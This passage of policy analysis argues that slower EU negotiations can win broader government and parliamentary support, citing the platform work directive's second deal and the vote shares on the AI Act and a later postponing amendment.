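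Taking more time can also help negotiators win governments' consent. In December 2023, three days after the deal on the AI Act, negotiators announced a deal on a directive for people who work through digital platforms, but too few governments supported it. The negotiators had to reach a second deal in February 2024, which the ambassadors confirmed on 11 March, three months after the first announcement. Announcing a deal before enough governments support it saves no time, and weak support would be a bigger problem for a joint AI project, because its members must keep paying after they have voted.

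Parliament's votes on the AI Act may show the same difference. The original law, after almost three years of work, won 523 of 618 votes (85%), counting abstentions in the total. The amendment that postponed its rules, seven months after it was proposed, won 423 of 654 (65%), with more than a quarter of the members abstaining. The lower support may have nothing to do with speed, because a different Parliament was voting, and the proposal delayed protections instead of creating them. Isolating the effect of speed would require comparing similar AI laws that passed at different speeds, and the EU has so far adopted too few.
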